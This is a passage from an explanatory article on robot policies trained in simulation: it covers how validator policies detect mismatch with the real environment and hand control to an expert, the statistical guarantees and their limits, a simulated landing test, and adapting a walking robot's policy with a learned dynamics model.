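A few validators are enough. If *K* validators and one further candidate are drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with $\pi_0$. The further candidate therefore disagrees before all the validators with a probability of at most 1/(*K* + 1), which is ten percent for nine validators. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to extend this to every candidate, including the unknown expert.

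With *n* recordings of each kind and a class Π of candidate policies, both the stopping rate in training and the excess cost in the test environment, as a share of the highest possible cost, shrink roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Longer episodes don't weaken the guarantee unless they raise the maximum cost or require a larger class of policies. The guarantee still requires a lot of data. With about 22,000 candidates and 42,000 recordings of each kind, one choice of settings guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the policy stops in at most 7 percent of training episodes and that its excess cost is at most 28 percent of the maximum.

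The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for robots. The method needs recordings of an expert who can already do the task on the real machine, and the basic theorem requires that expert to be in the class of candidates. Goel and colleagues extend the method to experts outside the class, and to different experts in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. Soundness also doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment, so a robot that halts at its first step on every real floor would satisfy it.

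Stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot arm can usually hold its position, but a walking robot with one foot in the air can't. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over, and compare the total cost with what it would have been had the expert been in control from the start. This version accounts for the risk that the policy leaves the robot in a position from which the expert can't recover.

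The researchers tested the idea only in a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to land. The training environment had no wind and a weaker initial push, and the test environment had a wind blowing to the right. In each of 20 repetitions, the learner received 30 recordings from each environment. The researchers replaced the exact selection of validators with a faster approximation, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and stopped the policy when its accumulated disagreement with any of three validators passed a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over control without wind but did so reliably with wind.

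### What to do after an alarm

Once engineers detect a mismatch, they can record more movements, refit the training distribution and retrain the policy. If a parameter's real value lies outside its randomized range, they should shift or widen the range. If the simulator omits a physical effect, they should improve the model or add random forces that imitate the effect. If the robot itself has changed, they also have to discard recordings made before the change, because fitting to old and new data together could produce parameters that match neither the old robot nor the new one.

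*Beyond Domain Randomization* adapts the policy directly to the new condition. The researchers trained a policy and a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, both in randomized simulation. They then recorded the real robot under the new condition, updated the network with these recordings, and continued training the policy using the network's predictions, without further trials on the robot. After adaptation, the two-legged robot succeeded in four of five trials with the 15-kilogram load and in all five on the oiled floor. With so few trials, even the five-for-five result is compatible with a true success rate of only about 50 percent, but the improvement over the earlier complete failure is clear.

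The choice of recordings mattered because a single policy visits only a small range of states, and outside that range the network may make predictions that look plausible but are wrong. The researchers therefore also ran earlier versions of the policy and versions with moderate random noise in their actions. They limited how much each training update could change the policy, to keep it close to situations covered by the recordings.

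This approach still requires the robot to collect useful data in conditions where its current policy fails. That is feasible in a laboratory with a safety harness, but much harder on a staircase or near people. The adapted policy is also fitted to one condition, so a robot that moves from an oiled floor to a dry one may need another policy or a way to recognize the change.
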